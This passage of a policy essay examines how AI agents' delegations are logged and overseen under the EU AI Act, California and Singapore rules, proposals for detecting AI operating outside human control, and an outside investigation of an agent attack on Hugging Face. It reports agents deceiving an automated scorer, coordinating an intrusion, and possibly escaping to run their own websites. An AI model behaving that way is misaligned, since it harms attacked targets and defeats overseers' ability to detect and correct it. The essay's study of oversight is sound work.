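Contracts can create these reporting duties, but only if the companies choose to include them. The EU's AI Act imposes some duties by law, mostly for high-risk systems. These include safety components of certain regulated products, as well as systems for use in eight listed areas, such as employment, education and law enforcement. An agent that screens job applicants would count as high-risk, but agents that buy paper probably would not.

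General-purpose agents are harder to classify. Under draft guidelines the European Commission published in May 2026, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all relevant materials. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that a disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if other materials suggest such uses are feasible.

In the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The main duties relevant to monitoring are as follows.

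| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Design the system to log events automatically, including those that help identify risks |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, suspend it if it poses a serious risk, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
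| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use, including its interaction with other AI systems where relevant |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them and sooner in the gravest cases |

These rules were due to apply to high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Many systems on the market by then will be exempt unless someone significantly changes their design. New prohibitions and rules for labelling AI-generated content are due to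 take effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

None of the six articles explicitly requires a record of delegation. Article 12 lists minimum log contents for remote biometric identification systems, including the people who verified each result, but has no similar list for agents. A provider could argue that a log of actions and times is enough, even if it doesn't show which grant an agent was using. A regulator could reply that when agents delegate to one another, the chain is necessary to identify risks. The technical standards that might settle this were not expected before the last quarter of 2026.

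The six-month minimum is also short. Suppose an employer's agent delegates background checks on job applicants to an agent at another company, which deletes its logs after six months. If a rejected applicant complains in the seventh month, the employer can show that it delegated the check but may not be able to show what the other agent did. The false certificates for Cloudflare's address went unnoticed for three times the six-month minimum. Companies can keep logs for longer, but data protection law may require them to have a reason.

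Gardhouse and colleagues also see a gap between Articles 14 and 26. Providers must design systems for human oversight and may leave some measures to deployers, but the researchers read the Act as not requiring deployers to carry them out. This reading seems too strict. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, which must describe the oversight measures, and refers to deployers "implementing" them. A deployer who ignored them would be taking a legal risk. The criticism of Article 14 itself is more convincing, because the article assumes that a person can follow a fast agent and stop it safely.

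The duty to report incidents has a similar weakness. It depends on a link between the system and the harm, which Gardhouse and colleagues point out is hard to establish when the evidence is spread across several companies. The Act reduces this problem by accepting a "reasonable likelihood" of a link. But providers of high-risk systems have no specific duty to report what their investigation found, so a regulator might learn that an incident happened without learning which delegation went wrong.

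Regulators can find out more, because national authorities can demand documentation and datasets, inspect premises unannounced and, under certain conditions, examine source code. But they can't recover a delegation record that nobody made, and they may lack the staff to read the records that exist. The EU's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, had about 125 staff in late 2025, across six units with many other tasks. METR, which evaluates a much narrower set of risks, had about 30. Gardhouse and colleagues put senior technical pay at the AI Office at $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $200,000 to $340,000 for technical roles at METR.

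These duties largely do not apply to tool providers. The company that makes a payment service or an electronic lock is often neither a provider nor a deployer under the Act, even though its log may be the best evidence of what an agent did. The Act relies mainly on contracts to get this information to the provider of a high-risk system.

People harmed by an agent have even fewer rights. They can complain to an authority, and someone affected by a significant decision can ask the deployer to explain the role a high-risk system played in it. The Act gives them no right to sue, although other laws may. The contractor who lost a laptop probably couldn't use the Act to see any of the three companies' records.

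### California and Singapore

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, regulates developers instead of particular uses. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models.

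As enacted, the law counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. It also counts a model's deception of its developer to evade controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue over whether the attack on Hugging Face qualified, because the agents tried to deceive an automated scorer and nobody was physically hurt. The law does not require logs of individual actions or delegations, and it places no duties on an office that only uses agents. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that laws of this type may miss capable agents from smaller companies.

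Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI comes closest to recommending a delegation record. The January 2026 version, from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends giving each agent its own identity, applying attenuation to users' grants to agents, and clearly recording those grants. In the purchasing example, this would cover the manager's grant to A. The framework is voluntary, so an organisation that ignores it faces no penalty unless a law or contract imposes one.

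### From agent identifiers to public signals

Before these laws took effect, *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed identifiers that show which agent is taking part in an interaction, real-time monitoring to flag problems, and activity logs for later investigation. The paper recognised that people who run their own agents could avoid a deployer's monitoring, and suggested that providers of computing power and tools could fill some of the gap. It also warned that this could threaten privacy and concentrate power.

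By 2026, these ideas appeared in official guidance but were not firmly required. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models lists agent identification and incident monitoring among possible safeguards, and lets developers decide whether they are appropriate. Gardhouse and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the 2024 paper, suggest that the EU bring together, in the AI Office or another central body, the information it already collects. This would let regulators compare incidents across companies, but it would not fill gaps in the companies' own logs.

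Another proposal relies on information that companies don't control. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) ask whether outsiders could use the methods for investigating weapons programmes and cyberattacks to detect an AI system operating outside human control. They interviewed 14 experts and identified 12 traces that such a system might leave. The table shows some of these traces with the paper's ratings.

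| Trace | Feasibility of monitoring | Value for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which users report manipulative or disobedient AI behaviour | High | High |
| An agent does far more than its task requires | High | High |
| Network traffic to companies that run AI models | Medium | High |
| Unexpected connections, or copies of a system on other computers | Low, but high with regulatory access | High |
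| Procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings | High | Medium |
| Constant activity at a pace no human could keep up | Medium | Low |

The Loss of Control Observatory at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has already collected hundreds of incidents from conversations that users posted publicly. Investigators could also use the public logs of web certificates to find a website that an escaped agent had set up, if they recognised it as suspicious.

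Bollinger and colleagues argue that monitoring traffic to AI providers is the most reliable method available, because advanced agents depend on a few companies' computers for their reasoning. They write that outsiders can do this without privileged access, but they also acknowledge that cloud companies hold the relevant data and call for agreements to share it. An agent that runs entirely on its owner's computers would produce no such traffic.

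Public signals are even less useful for tracing authority. A posted conversation might show an agent buying something its user didn't want, but not which grant it used. In the Hugging Face case, linking the agents to OpenAI required both companies' private records. Bollinger and colleagues describe public monitoring as a complement to closed sources, and want it done by an international network of monitors funded from outside the AI industry. They had no confirmed case of loss of control to test their methods on.

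### Reasons to keep the records closed

If every grant leads back to a person, a log of agents' work also records people's work. The manager's employer could use it to see when she works and how often she changes her mind. Leaving out the content of messages helps only partly, because a grant to book appointments at a cancer clinic is revealing by itself. The company could replace names with codes, keep the key elsewhere and forbid using the log to assess staff. An investigator would then need a reason to ask for a name, as regulators do with trading records. These measures reduce the intrusion, but staff still have to trust the employer to follow its own rules.

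Companies also have secrets to protect. Vendor 1 might reasonably refuse to show its customers which couriers it uses and on what terms. It could instead give the office a hash of each grant now and reveal the grant only if something goes wrong:

h = H(r, grant)

Here r is a long random number that Vendor 1 keeps secret. If the hash didn't include r, the office could hash the likely terms for every courier in the city and see which result matched. If Vendor 1 later reveals r and the grant, the office can confirm that nobody has altered the grant. Vendor 1 could refuse, so the contract should make refusal a breach.

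Tomašev and colleagues suggest a more powerful method, the zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone prove a fact about data without revealing the data. Vendor 1 could use one to prove that every grant in its log expires by Friday evening, but not that the log is complete.

Pooling delegation records in a central store makes investigations easier, but it also makes theft more damaging, because the records would show a thief which agents can move money, for whom and within what limits. Organisations could instead keep their own logs and share only an index of who holds the records for each delegation. The index would still reveal who does business with whom, and an investigation would fail if one company lost its part. Even so, sharing an index is probably a better compromise for most companies than a central store. A regulator could require central copies of the records for the few kinds of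 action that can do the most damage.

The most troubling objection is that companies may keep records mainly to look responsible. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* describes how organisations assign a human reviewer and then increase the number of decisions until that person can't examine them properly. In one reported case, doctors at the US health insurer Cigna rejected claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, yet a log would name a responsible doctor for every decision.

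A better test is whether the organisation's ability to explain, stop and correct decisions grows with their number. The Stanford article calls this "accountability elasticity". If the number of decisions doubles and staff can hear only 20% more appeals, the elasticity is 0.2. A low figure isn't always a problem, since ten times as many catalogue searches don't need ten times as many reviewers. It is more worrying when the decisions can seriously harm people, as in Cigna's case. An auditor could also ask how many alarms staff investigated and what they changed as a result, because evidence of this is harder to fake than a full log.

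### Six days inside OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much outsiders can learn when a company gives them access. Shortly before the investigation began, METR set out what such work requires, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The table compares those requirements with the access that Wijk and colleagues received.

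| What METR wanted for outside investigators | What they received at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model that most of the agents ran on |
| Complete transcripts, or environments to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps and none with times for individual actions |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
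| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None, because the origins of the behaviour in training were outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI said that its own researchers could no longer use the research model either. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request data. They had seven agreed questions, including one that OpenAI had added, and OpenAI set the dates they could examine. The agreement excluded the company's safeguards, its own investigation and any attacks on other targets.

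The investigators' access improved with each visit. OpenAI had planned for two days and at first provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI invited them back twice and added a much larger one. They had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was the name of an agent, usually the one that had sent out hundreds of assignments. They would have missed the identity of this central coordinator if the investigation had ended after two days as planned.

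OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the terms. It allowed 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and removed some details of how the research model was trained and used. In return, the investigators could state at the top of the report whether the company had removed anything important to their conclusions without disclosing it, and they stated that it had not. This safeguard is useful because readers would at least have known about a serious disagreement.

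METR took no payment, but the investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the transcripts. OpenAI also raised their usage limit tenfold, from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Few outsiders could afford that much access themselves. Wijk and colleagues admit that, while drafting the report and negotiating redactions, they considered whether a harsh account would discourage other companies from inviting investigators. They stand by their conclusions, but an investigator with a legal right of entry would not have had to consider whether companies would still invite them.

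The EU's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model, demand access to it and appoint independent experts to help. But the AI Act generally excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market. The Office might therefore have been able to examine only GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public, and not the unreleased research model.
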